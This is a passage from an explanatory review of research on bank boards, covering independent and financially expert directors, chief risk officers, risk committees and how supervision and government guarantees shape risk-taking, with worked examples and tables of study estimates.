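Pathan found that banks took more risk where the rules placed fewer restrictions on shareholders' power, but less risk where more directors were independent of management. We would expect this if shareholders want risk and independent directors do not always do what shareholders want. Independent directors may worry about their reputations, or about what a supervisor will say if the bank fails.

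### The crisis as a natural experiment

Several of these researchers argue that the crisis largely removes the selection problem created by companies choosing their own directors. Beltratti and Stulz say it is implausible that banks chose their boards before 2007 in anticipation of the crisis. Erkens and colleagues call the crisis a largely external shock, and Fernandes and colleagues say that measuring boards just before it can "largely eliminate" the problem.

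A bank's losses in 2008 cannot have caused it to appoint particular directors in 2006, but a third factor could have affected both the losses and the appointments. The crisis hit every bank, but how hard it hit depended on what each bank owned and how it borrowed. Banks had chosen those things too, often over many years, and the same history may have shaped their boards.

Suppose boards have no effect on losses, and a country has 50 banks that borrow from money markets and 50 that rely on deposits. In a crisis the first group loses 70 percent and the second 30 percent. The market-funded banks have more international investors, who prefer shareholder-friendly boards, so 40 of them have such boards, compared with 10 of the deposit-funded banks. Banks with shareholder-friendly boards will then lose 62 percent on average:

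(40 × 70 + 10 × 30) / 50 = 62

The other banks will lose 38 percent. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a 24-point gap, all of it due to funding.

This example resembles the real banks in one respect. In the 2009 paper, deposits were 73 percent of assets at the best-performing quarter of banks and 53 percent at the worst-performing quarter. Beltratti and Stulz adjusted for the banks' 2006 deposits, capital, size and returns, and the board result still held. In later research, they also considered exposure to American property. These adjustments make the finding more credible, but they account only for differences between the banks that balance-sheet figures capture.

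Some of those differences had probably existed for years. In his slides, Stulz describes work with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Robert Prilmeier on how banks fared in the financial crisis of 1998. For a large bank, each percentage point of lower return in that crisis predicted about one point of lower return in the crisis a decade later. Banks that did badly both times had fragile funding. Something lasting about these banks made them vulnerable well before the boards of 2006 could have caused it.

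The crisis studies measure each board once and compare different banks, so they can't control for such lasting traits the way a difference-in-differences study could. The crisis hit the banks' assets and funding, but no outside event had given some banks more independent directors than others.

Erkens and colleagues also found that firms with more independent boards raised more equity, which would be less expected if independence went with low returns only by coincidence. This helps their case, but the same hidden weakness could produce both results. A firm with many bad assets has low returns and needs new capital, whoever sits on its board. Adjusting for writedowns accounts only for the losses that firms had recognised by September 2008, and many firms had not yet recognised all of their losses.

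## Financial expertise on bank boards

A director can be independent of a bank's managers and still not understand what the bank does. In 2006 JPMorgan Chase had twelve independent directors, including the president of a natural history museum and the heads of a restaurant company and a cable television company. Minton and colleagues classified only two of them as financial experts.

After the crisis, regulators pressed banks to appoint more experts. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, was reportedly frustrated by Citigroup's losses and by the shortage of commercial banking experience in its leadership. The news article *Citi adds three directors to board in response to regulatory probe* reports that Citigroup then appointed new directors.

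### Two predictions about experts

The case for experts is that they can recognise a bad bet and stop it. If managers want to buy complicated mortgage securities, a director who has traded them can ask what would happen if house prices fell, while one who hasn't may have to rely on the managers' judgement.

Financial expertise could instead increase risk-taking. An expert director who serves shareholders will notice when they stand to gain from a bad gamble at the expense of the bank's creditors, which a director without a background in finance may miss, and may support the gamble.

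Both predictions assume that experts judge risk well. In a summary of their research, Minton and colleagues suggest that experts may instead accept complex investments more readily because they are used to them. Posner, a lawyer commenting on the research in *So Much for Expertise*, explains that such directors might not ask the basic questions a less sophisticated director would. Expert boards could then take risks that are bad even for shareholders.

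### Experts at American banks, 2003 to 2008

Minton and colleagues studied institutions with more than $1 billion in assets. Only about a quarter of the independent directors were financial experts under the study's definition, which was broad and based on directors' jobs.

A typical board had about nine independent directors. The table uses the estimates of Minton and colleagues to show the difference associated with having one more expert among the nine. "Large" institutions are those with above-median assets, a threshold of only about $3 billion.

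| Outcome | All institutions | Large institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily share-price volatility, 2003–2006 | +0.02 points (borderline) | +0.03 points |
| Tier 1 ratio, 2006 (commercial banks only) | −0.1 points (could be chance) | −0.2 points |
| Return in 2006 | +1.5 points | +0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Return in 2007–2008 | −3.1 points | −5.3 points |
| Return in 2007–2008, adjusted for loans, deposits and property exposure | −1.7 points (could be chance) | −4.2 points |

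Large banks with more financial experts on their boards had slightly more volatile shares and less capital before the crisis, and did much worse during it. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), describes the gain before the crisis as weak and the losses during it as strong. Over the whole period, shareholder returns were significantly worse at banks with more experts.

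Minton and colleagues conclude that experts supported risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time. The evidence only partly fits this account. The extra risk was clearest at large institutions, but the gain in 2006 was not, although the estimate for large institutions is imprecise. The extra risk also looks too small to explain the losses. One more expert was associated with volatility about 2 percent above the pre-crisis average of 1.6 percent a day, but with a return 5 percentage points lower in the crisis. Either the usual risk measures did not capture most of the danger, or these banks differed in some other way.

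Property lending could explain the link between financial experts and crisis returns, since it strongly predicted losses. The link disappeared in the full sample when Minton and colleagues adjusted for property lending and other features of the balance sheet. They suggest that experts may have been more common at banks with a lot of property loans, but they found no such pattern when they tested for it directly. The adjusted comparison also covered 175 institutions instead of 213, which may account for some of the change.

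Some results also changed between drafts. In one 2010 version of their paper, Minton and colleagues report that banks with more experts were more likely to receive bailout money, but in the October 2010 version they find no relationship.

Apergis (2019), in *Financial Experts on the Board*, also found that financial experts on British bank boards were associated with higher risk, especially at large banks, and with better performance. Shareholders would hope for better performance from expert directors, but the finding doesn't establish what creditors or taxpayers should expect.

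### Rubber stamps and selection

A chief executive who wants to take risks might choose experts because they will approve her plans and make them look respectable. The experts would then be a result of the bank's appetite for risk, not a cause of it. If this were common, the link between experts and risk should be strongest where chief executives had the most power over appointments. Minton and colleagues considered this explanation and found no evidence for it.

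Other research also suggests that powerful chief executives do not generally seek out experts. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint accounting experts to their audit committees, especially experienced, high-status experts with no social ties to the chief executive. But powerful chief executives may prefer an investor who likes bold strategies to an accountant who checks the books, so the finding does not rule out that financial experts on bank boards rubber-stamp the chief executive's decisions.

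Selection could also occur without a domineering chief executive. A bank expanding into derivatives needs directors who understand derivatives, and the whole board may agree to recruit them. The bank's risk would then rise along with its share of experts, even if the new directors had no influence.

In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and Metzger (2012) found that a bank's country explained most of the variation in board independence but little of the variation in outside directors' banking experience. Apparently, national rules and customs influence how many independent directors a bank has, but the bank largely decides how many of them know banking. Selection is therefore a more serious problem for research on expertise than for research on independence.

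Minton and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured appetite for risk might have led some banks both to appoint financial experts and to make losses, and that these banks might have done even worse without the experts. They could not settle the question by comparing each bank with itself over time, because boards changed too little.

### Years in banking and the opposite result

Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, studied 398 American banks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured expertise by years in the financial sector, which averaged 8.8 for outside directors, with a standard deviation of 3.8 between banks.

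Banks whose boards had above-median financial experience lost 34 percent of their value in 2007 and 2008, while the others lost 46 percent. After adjusting for bank size and various board features, Fernandes and Fich estimate that 3.8 more years of experience was associated with a return about 4 percentage points higher. Experience made no detectable difference to returns before the crisis. In the three days around the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, shares in banks with more experienced boards returned about 1.2 percentage points more than shares in the others.

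About 1 percent of the banks with more experienced boards failed, compared with 4.7 percent of the others. But only about eleven banks in the sample failed, and the estimate became only borderline significant once Fernandes and Fich adjusted for other features.

The two studies disagree about crisis returns, and differences in their controls, samples and definitions could all contribute. They cannot be compared on risk before the crisis because Fernandes and Fich did not measure it.

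Different control variables are probably the least important reason the two studies disagree. Fernandes and Fich did not adjust for capital, deposits or property lending. But when Minton and colleagues left out deposits and property lending, experts looked worse, so using fewer controls alone would be unlikely to turn their negative result into a positive one.

The samples may matter more. The median bank in Fernandes and Fich's sample had a market value of about $200 million. At the ratio of market value to assets typical of Minton and colleagues' sample, such a bank would have had a little over $1 billion in assets, the minimum for inclusion in that sample. Perhaps half of Fernandes and Fich's banks would have been too small for Minton and colleagues, who found the largest losses at large banks. This could explain why Fernandes and Fich did not find a negative relationship, but not why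 they found a positive one.

The studies differ most in how they define financial expertise. More than a third of Minton and colleagues' experts were academics or finance executives at non-financial companies, whose main jobs would add no years to Fernandes and Fich's count of experience. Fernandes and Fich also counted years served on the boards of financial companies, and their stated method does not exclude the bank's own board. A dentist who had been a director of her local bank for fifteen years could therefore count as having fifteen years of experience. A high average may partly reflect long-serving directors at stable banks, which might well survive a crisis better for other reasons.

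Another possibility is that long experience in banking makes directors more careful, while general financial skill makes them more confident. Neither study can test this, because neither applied both definitions of expertise to the same banks.

### Capital targets at 572 banks

Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas, in *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, used a longer period, from 2001 to 2014, and a sample of 572 listed banks. They asked how much capital a bank aims to hold and how quickly it moves towards that level. Their model is

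Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁ = λ·(E* − Eₜ₋₁) + εₜ

where E is the ratio of equity to assets, E* is the bank's target, λ is the share of the gap that it closes each year and ε is random variation. Nobody can observe the target, so the model infers it from the bank's characteristics, including its board.

On average, banks closed about 22 percent of the gap between their actual and target equity each year (λ ≈ 0.22). At that rate, a bank with equity of 8 percent and a target of 10 percent would reach about 8.4 percent after one year and 9.3 percent after four.

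Banks with more financial experts on their boards had higher capital targets. Gilani and colleagues estimate that replacing two non-experts with two experts would raise the target by about 2.2 percentage points, from roughly 10 to 12 percent of assets. Banks with more experts also increased their capital faster when they were below target, partly by issuing more new shares. Having more experts made no detectable difference to how fast banks returned to their target from above.

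In Gilani and colleagues' data, independence went with lower capital targets and expertise with higher ones. This is almost the reverse of the findings of Minton and colleagues, who linked independence to lower risk and expertise to less capital. The stricter rules after 2008 don't seem to explain the difference, because Gilani and colleagues report similar results for the years before the crisis. They again defined experts more broadly, including people with a business or finance degree who had never worked in finance. The estimated targets also have surprisingly small margins of error for a sample of this size, so the result may be less certain than it appears.

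Gilani and colleagues used the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, to look for firmer evidence. The Act required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee that included an expert in risk management. Of 32 banks that already had such a committee, 21 appointed a new financial expert to the board after the Act and 11 did not. Capital targets rose more at the 21, and those below their target moved towards it faster. The comparison is useful, but the groups are very small, and the banks still had some choice about whether to appoint an expert, so a bank that had already decided to become safer may have been more likely to appoint one.

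The link between experts and capital was stronger when the experts worked in finance or held several directorships in the industry, and so had more to lose from a bank's failure. It was also stronger at banks under closer supervision. Experts' incentives may therefore matter as much as their skill.

### Bankers on other companies' boards

Directors may also serve interests outside the company. In *Financial Expertise of Directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) studied financial experts on the boards of non-financial companies. When commercial bankers joined, companies obtained more outside funding, and their investment depended less on their available cash. The extra funding went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, rather than to companies that had good projects but couldn't get loans, where it would have been helpful.

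Such companies are attractive borrowers for a bank, so a banker on the board may steer them towards loans that are safe for the bank but of little use to shareholders. Companies with investment bankers on their boards had larger bond issues and made worse acquisitions, and investment banks earn fees from both.

The bankers may have been taking advantage of their position or giving bad advice. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Impact of Boards with Financial Expertise on Corporate Policies*, Tate says the research cannot show which. Either way, their expertise changed what companies did without clearly helping shareholders.

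### Experience in managing risk

Directors experienced in limiting risk may affect a bank's risk-taking differently from directors experienced in making deals. The Dodd-Frank requirement is based on this reasoning, and evidence on experts who sit on risk committees is more directly relevant to it than studies of finance backgrounds in general.

Recent failures suggest that such experience is not enough by itself. In 2022 Credit Suisse chose two new directors, whom the chair of its risk committee praised for their experience in banking, finance and risk (GARP, 2022). The bank collapsed the following year. They could hardly have repaired it in that time, so we can infer little about their abilities. But a commentary from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) blames the board's unwillingness to have difficult discussions, which expertise would not necessarily cure. Silicon Valley Bank also failed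 in 2023. *Boards of Banks* (2026), a later version of Ferreira and colleagues' paper, quotes the Federal Reserve's criticism that the bank's directors had not held senior leaders accountable.

### Expertise under a given mandate

Experts seem to be better monitors when the task is clear. Wang, Xie and Zhu's *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (2015) found that companies manipulated their earnings less when directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee, and overpaid their chief executives less when such directors sat on the pay committee. Shareholders benefit from both. The task is less clear when monitoring a bank's risk, because shareholders and creditors may disagree about how much risk the bank should take.

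Suppose managers bring ten proposals to a bank's board. Four are simple and good for everyone. The other six are complicated. Three of these would lose money for both shareholders and creditors, and three would benefit shareholders at creditors' expense. Experts who serve shareholders will approve seven of the ten, while experts who serve creditors will approve only the four simple ones.

Both predictions about experts can be correct at different banks, because whether experts make a bank safer depends on the directors they replace. If non-experts trust the managers and approve all ten, experts who serve shareholders will stop three bad bets. If non-experts refuse anything they don't understand, the same experts will let through three gambles that the old board would have blocked.

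The ability to spot a bad bet is still valuable, and the losses of some German public banks whose directors knew little about finance suggest that ignorance doesn't protect a bank. But experts who serve shareholders would still approve the three proposals that hurt only creditors. To stop those, a bank would need experts with a duty to creditors or the deposit insurer, or a supervisor who penalizes directors who approve such gambles.

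## Risk officers and board risk committees at banks

Even expert directors learn about a bank's risks mainly from what its staff measure and report. At a large bank, most of that work falls to the risk management function, which is separate from the traders and lenders and enforces limits on the risks they take. A chief risk officer (CRO) runs the function, and a board committee often oversees it. Directors who want the bank to take less risk depend on this function to carry out that decision.

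### How a limit reaches a trading desk

The board begins by approving a risk appetite, a statement of how much the bank is willing to lose. Suppose it decides that the bank should lose no more than $2 billion in a severe recession. Executives divide that amount among the bank's businesses and give trading $500 million. The CRO's staff then translate the trading share into limits that a desk can check every day. A common one uses value at risk, the loss that a desk should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, it is

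VaR = 2.33·σ·P

where σ is the daily volatility and P is the size of the position. A bond desk with a limit of $6 million and a volatility of 0.5 percent a day can hold about $515 million of bonds. If it goes over the limit, it must sell, hedge or get permission to stay there.

The limit can fail at any of these steps. Directors can raise the risk appetite. Executives can raise the desk's limit, grant repeated exceptions, leave a position out of the calculation, or change an assumption. If they lower the volatility estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, the bond desk can hold $644 million without a breach, and a board that looks only at breaches won't notice the extra risk.

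Lehman Brothers did several of these things. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman raised its firm-wide risk limit as its investments grew. The firm also left much of its commercial property, private equity and buyout lending out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad market. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, lost the post in 2007 after opposing some of the firm's growing risks. The board's finance and risk committee met only twice that year.

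At HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008, Paul Moore lost his job as head of regulatory risk after criticising the bank's sales culture. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that his successor was a sales manager with no background in risk management. HBOS denied that it had dismissed him for his warnings. His best-documented work concerned retail sales, while the largest losses came from corporate lending. But *An accident waiting to happen* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) found that successive heads of risk at HBOS lacked experience in the field and knew that their promotion depended on other parts of the bank.

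According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the bank had breached its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it began assuming that depositors would leave their money in place for longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing what the bank owned. It then had no chief risk officer for about eight months. The review also criticised the board's lack of experience with large banks, although the risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before.

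Banks that survived may have overruled their risk officers just as often, so finding out whether a strong risk function helps requires comparing many banks.

### Measuring the strength of a risk function

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012; final version published in 2013) made that comparison for 72 large US bank holding companies. They built a yearly index from six features. Four describe the CRO: whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and the CRO's pay (without shares and options) as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay. The other two describe the board's risk committee: whether any independent member has worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

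The index is a weighted sum of these features:

RMI = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights using principal component analysis and recalculated them every year. Roughly, this method chooses the weights that let a single number capture as much of the variation between banks as possible, so features that tend to occur together get the most weight. The weight on the CRO's relative pay therefore depends on how closely pay tracks the other five features, not on how well it predicts risk.

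Some of the pay figures are guesses. Companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and most CROs were not among them, so the researchers assumed that these CROs earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. For banks without a CRO, they used the pay of the chief financial officer or the fifth-best-paid executive, which treats these banks as if they had one. This choice probably weakens the results, which became stronger when the researchers gave these banks a zero instead.

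The share of the banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) rose from 40 percent in 1994 to 100 percent by 2008, under a definition broad enough to include a chief credit officer with bank-wide duties. The CRO was among the five best-paid executives at 11 percent of banks in 1994 and 44 percent in 2009. The data on directors' experience are less reliable, because the paper's overall average for experienced risk committees, 31 percent, is lower than its figure for every year.

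Just before the crisis Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, and JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18. Citigroup, which later needed repeated government help, scored 0.48. Wachovia was an exception to the pattern, because it scored an above-average 0.83 but had to sell itself in 2008.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11 percent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans (those at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank had stopped counting interest) and earned higher profits and stock returns. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that link disappeared after a fuller adjustment for size, so it is unclear how they avoided losses.

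Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, an index score one standard deviation higher went with about 5 percent less tail risk in the next year, or 13 percent less when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. The average fall on the worst days was 4.7 percent, so these estimates correspond to falls of about 4.4 or 4.1 percent. The 13 percent estimate describes a change that was rare for a single bank relative to the others, because fixed differences between banks, the year and other recorded features explain 95 percent of the variation in the index.

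Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's risk committee separately. During the crisis, lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns were associated mainly with the committee's quality, and higher profits mainly with the CRO's pay. Over the whole period, only the CRO's pay predicted lower tail risk, and neither measure predicted it when they compared each bank with itself over time. The evidence is firmer for the whole index than for either part, so it is hard for a regulator to know what to require.

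Banks with more independent directors had stronger risk functions, but those with more financially experienced directors had weaker ones, perhaps because these banks relied on the directors instead. Weaker controls may therefore explain some of the crisis losses that Minton and colleagues found at banks with expert boards.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A CRO who reports only to the chief executive can warn the board only if the chief executive allows it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied 372 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* and collected details of reporting lines at 85 of the larger ones. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The table gives their estimates for the 85 banks, adjusted for size, capital, loans and other features.

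| Feature in 2006 | Stock return, July 2007 to December 2008 | Return on equity, 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| CRO reports to the board | +24 points | +10 points |
| CRO reports to the chief executive | −28 points | −17 points |
| CRO is on the executive board | −4 points (could be chance) | 0 points (could be chance) |
| Bank has a separate risk committee | −31 points | −24 points |
| Each yearly meeting of that committee | +5 points | +5 points |

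The 52-point gap in stock returns between the two reporting lines is very large, about twice the 26 percent that the average bank in this group lost. But the sample has only 13 banks, so two or three unusual ones could have produced much of the gap. The committee estimates imply that banks with a risk committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, while the average committee met about four times.

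Aebi and colleagues argue that chief executives want growth and that a chief risk officer (CRO) who reports to them will struggle to restrain it. They add that a powerful CRO may cost shareholders money in good years. The low status of risk management makes the first point plausible. An earlier draft of the paper, *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010), cites a survey of 500 senior managers in which 76 percent felt that their banks still looked down on risk management as a support function.

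But their study measures shareholders' losses, not how much risk the banks took. They also acknowledge that they had no good instrument to deal with selection. Their findings still held after they adjusted for each bank's returns in the 1998 crisis, so a long-standing weakness is a less likely explanation.

### Cautious banks or effective risk officers?

A cautious bank may take less risk and also give its chief risk officer (CRO) more power, even if the CRO has no effect on that risk. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. They also describe a hedging channel, in which a bank that plans to take large risks has more use for a strong risk function. This could partly hide how much a CRO reduces risk.

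They found signs of both. Banks with less capital, more derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility tended to have stronger risk functions, as the hedging channel predicts. But the banks whose shares fell most in 1998, the year of the Russian debt crisis, had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. This fits a lasting culture better than a calculated response to risk.

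Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but not of a change in the bank's attitude to risk. For example, a new chief executive who wants a safer bank might cut risk and promote the CRO in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from how much scores rose between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. They assumed that these increases could affect the bank's risk only through its own risk function. The results held, but each size group contained only about six banks, and banks of similar size share regulators and markets that could affect their risk directly.

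Ellul and Yerramilli also used a dynamic panel estimate, much like that of Wintoki and colleagues, and again found that stronger risk functions came before lower tail risk. The standard check on that model returned a p-value of 1, which often means the model has too many instruments for the check to detect a problem. They think both influence and selection are at work and are very difficult to separate.

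### Committees and officers required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act offers a better test because it imposed these arrangements on some banks. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate risk committee with an independent chair. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO who reported to both the committee and the chief executive. Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion in 2018.

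Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, excluding the years between the law and each bank's compliance. They also compared banks above and below the asset thresholds, using banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets to study the risk committee requirement and banks with $20 billion to $80 billion to study the chief risk officer requirement.

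Risk fell sharply after the law, but it did not fall further at banks that had to create a risk committee. The comparison with banks that already complied gave weak evidence that requiring a chief risk officer increased risk, and the comparison of banks near the size threshold showed no effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that neither requirement affected risk. The safer conclusion is that they detected no reduction, because few banks were close to either threshold and other rules, such as stress tests, began at the same sizes.

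Strong risk functions could still have an effect, because the law mostly changed banks that had chosen not to have a CRO or a risk committee, where a new one probably had little power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also describe research by Hines and Peters, who judged that risk committees formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a CRO. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks.

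Setting a risk appetite may matter more than creating a risk officer post. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators intervened, found that banks whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed significantly better. However, better performance doesn't show that these banks took less risk, and banks that adopted the practices readily may already have been better run.

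Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that nobody should expect a good risk committee to lower risk. Many large banks had one before the law required it, and establishing one did not reduce risk on average. Stulz has long argued that good risk management keeps a bank at the level of risk best for its shareholders, which may be higher than its current level. A powerful chief risk officer can stop a trader who ignores the board's limits, but cannot stop a gamble the board has approved.

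## How supervision and government guarantees change what independent bank directors do

Whether directors approve a risky strategy depends partly on who would bear the losses and whom the directors need to please. A government guarantee gives directors who serve shareholders a reason to accept more risk, but a supervisor who can block or remove them gives them a reason to refuse it. The same kind of board could therefore be associated with more risk at one bank and less at another.

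Government guarantees probably explain some of the link between shareholder-friendly boards and risk. Anginer and colleagues suggested this when they found that banks with such boards held less capital. Independence from management follows a different pattern. In *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change*, Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey found that board independence at large banks was associated with more caution after 2009 than before, but only if governments had rescued the banks.

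### Four comparisons across 72 countries

The IMF study by Brandão Marques and colleagues is the broadest evidence that independent boards go with less risk. It relates boards to eight measures of risk in four ways:

- The quarter of banks with the most independent boards in 2007 against the quarter with the least, by their risk from 2009 to 2013.
- Each bank against itself from year to year between 2005 and 2013, using the previous year's board.
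- The change in each bank's board between 2005–07 and 2011–13 against the change in its risk.
- Boards in 2007 against risk in 2008, the worst year of the crisis.

Each comparison produces eight t-statistics, one for each measure of risk. The researchers combine them into a single figure:

z = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₈) / √8

A negative figure means less risk at banks with more independent boards. The last column of the table is a rough recalculation, explained below.

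| Comparison | Combined z | Measures with a clear fall (t below −2) | Combined z if the results overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least independent | −3.0 | 1 of 8 | −1.4 |
| Each bank from year to year | −5.1 | 3 of 8 | −2.4 |
| Long-run changes | −2.3 | 1 of 8 | −1.1 |
| 2008 only | −3.7 | 0 of 8 | −1.7 |

The formula treats the eight results as separate pieces of evidence, but some of them measure nearly the same thing, since a share that falls a long way on its worst days is also volatile. The last column uses a divisor of 6 instead of 2.83, which would be right if the results had an average correlation of 0.5. Brandão Marques and colleagues allow for the overlap by raising the usual threshold from 1.96 to about 2.2, but that may not be enough. Only the year-to-year result would still be clear. It also held in a dynamic panel estimate, the method that Wintoki and colleagues recommend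 when boards respond to past performance.

The estimated effect is large. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of independent directors, or one seat on a board of ten, was associated with as large a fall in tail risk as a 2.3-point increase in the Tier 1 capital ratio. A bank with $60 billion of risk-weighted assets would need about $1.4 billion of new capital to raise its ratio that much. That is a lot to expect from one director, and the comparison makes the overall result look stronger than it is because it uses tail risk, the measure most closely linked to independence.

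American banks also make up 373 of the 533 banks in the regression of tail risk on board characteristics. When Brandão Marques and colleagues split the sample, independence was still associated with less risk in the United States, but they could not detect a link among banks elsewhere, among European banks alone, or among banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Smaller samples make any link harder to detect. When they pooled all the banks and let the effect differ by region, they found the link in both the English-speaking countries and advanced Europe.

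The missing result for large banks is more troubling, because those are the banks that creditors most expect a government to save. The table's first comparison covers only banks above $10 billion, but almost half of its combined figure comes from a single measure, the bank's share of system-wide losses.

Brandão Marques and colleagues also found that oversight by boards and risk managers was more strongly linked to low risk in countries with effective governments and courts, and where banks faced few restrictions on what business they could do. The link was not consistently stronger where supervisors had more official power. It should have been stronger there if supervisors were making directors careful, although supervisors may seldom use the powers they have.

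### Banks close to default

Shareholders should want more risk as a bank's equity runs out, and Brandão Marques and colleagues examined this for 2008. They used Moody's estimates of each bank's chance of default in 2007 to test whether pay and ownership were related differently to risk at the weaker banks.

In 2008, banks were riskier when their chief executives received more of their pay in shares or options, and when insiders owned more of the shares. Both links were stronger the closer the bank was to default, and both appeared in most of the eight measures of risk. In the study as a whole, equity pay went with less risk, so it seems to encourage caution at healthy banks but risk-taking at those that are failing.

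This finding concerns pay and insider ownership, not independent directors. Independence was associated with less risk in 2008, as in other years. An outside director with few shares and a reputation to protect may have little to gain from a last gamble, but these regressions don't show whether independent directors at the very weakest banks behaved differently.

A lender can gamble this way without government guarantees, though deposit insurance makes the strategy easier to keep up. Becht and colleagues describe New Century, an American mortgage lender that financed a $13 billion portfolio with bonds. When rising interest rates hurt the portfolio in 2004, the company moved heavily into interest-only loans, whose value depended even more on house prices. It also raised the share of profits it paid to shareholders from 5 to 90 percent.

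Weak banks don't always gamble. Becht and colleagues cite research by Peydró and others in which fragile Italian banks reduced their risk during crises, but they argue that a bank can lower its measured risk while choosing assets that favour shareholders over creditors. This is possible, but it makes risk-shifting difficult to disprove, because both a rise and a fall in measured risk would be consistent with it.

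### Large banks before and after a rescue

Vallascas and colleagues studied 262 banks in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014. They started from the 500 largest listed banks in the world and kept those with enough data on their boards and share prices. Japan and the United States supply about a third of the observations. In outline, their model is

riskₜ = a + β·Iₜ₋₁ + γ·(Iₜ₋₁ × Pₜ) + other factors

where I is the board's independence and P is 1 in the years after 2009 and 0 before. Independence has the effect β in the earlier years and β + γ in the later ones, so a negative γ means that independent boards became more cautious. It was negative for all three measures of risk: the Z-score (with its sign reversed), share-price volatility and tail risk. After 2009 more independent boards also went with rising capital and steadier earnings.

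The change disappeared among banks that had not needed a government rescue, where independence made no detectable difference to risk before or after the crisis. This fits the IMF's finding of no clear effect at large banks. At most of the world's big banks, then, there is little sign that independent directors reduce risk.

Vallascas and colleagues also found that banks with more independent boards at the end of 2006 were more likely to need a rescue and received more public money relative to their size. The researchers interpret this as a sign that independent directors had monitored badly. But as with the American rescue fund, these directors may instead have been more willing to accept capital.

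Supervisors' expectations plausibly explain the later change. Independent directors want to be invited onto other boards, so they have a reason to do what the industry considers a good job. Before the crisis, that mostly meant serving shareholders. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told boards to consider depositors and other stakeholders as well, and to maintain a good relationship with their supervisor. Supervisors can reject a candidate or remove a director, so ignoring them can end a director's career in banking.

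New guidance can't be the whole explanation, because banks that had never needed a rescue received it too. Vallascas and colleagues point out that regulators and the press watched rescued banks more closely. But a rescue also brings in public capital, and several governments, including those of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, limited executives' pay at the banks they supported. Rescued banks with independent boards had also received the most public money for their size, which suggests that they had the largest capital shortfalls. Their capital might have risen faster than other rescued banks' even if their directors had done nothing unusual.

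The way Vallascas and colleagues calculate the Z-score could exaggerate the change as well. They measure the variability of a bank's earnings in a given year by how far that year's return on assets is from the bank's average over the whole period. Suppose a bank with equity of 6 percent earns 1.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2007, loses 3 percent in each of the next two years, and earns 0.4 percent a year from 2010 to 2014. Its average return is −0.04 percent. The Z-score is

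before the crisis: (1.2 + 6) / 1.24 = 5.8

after the crisis: (0.4 + 6) / 0.44 = 14.5

The bank appears more than twice as safe after the crisis, although its equity is unchanged and its earnings were perfectly steady in both periods. This distortion most affects banks with larger crisis losses. It doesn't affect volatility or tail risk, which moved in the same direction, so it can't explain the whole finding.

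A direct order from a supervisor gives cleaner evidence. During the pandemic in 2020, American regulators restricted large banks' payments to shareholders, then later relaxed the limits. Fringuellotti and Kroen, as reported by Becht and colleagues, found that the banks' shares fell in value and their debt rose in value when the limits came in. When the limits eased, share prices rose and insurance against the banks' default became more expensive. Banks constrained by the limits also lent less to risky borrowers. The regulators had moved risk from creditors back to shareholders without replacing any directors.

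### Credit Suisse and the wrong objective

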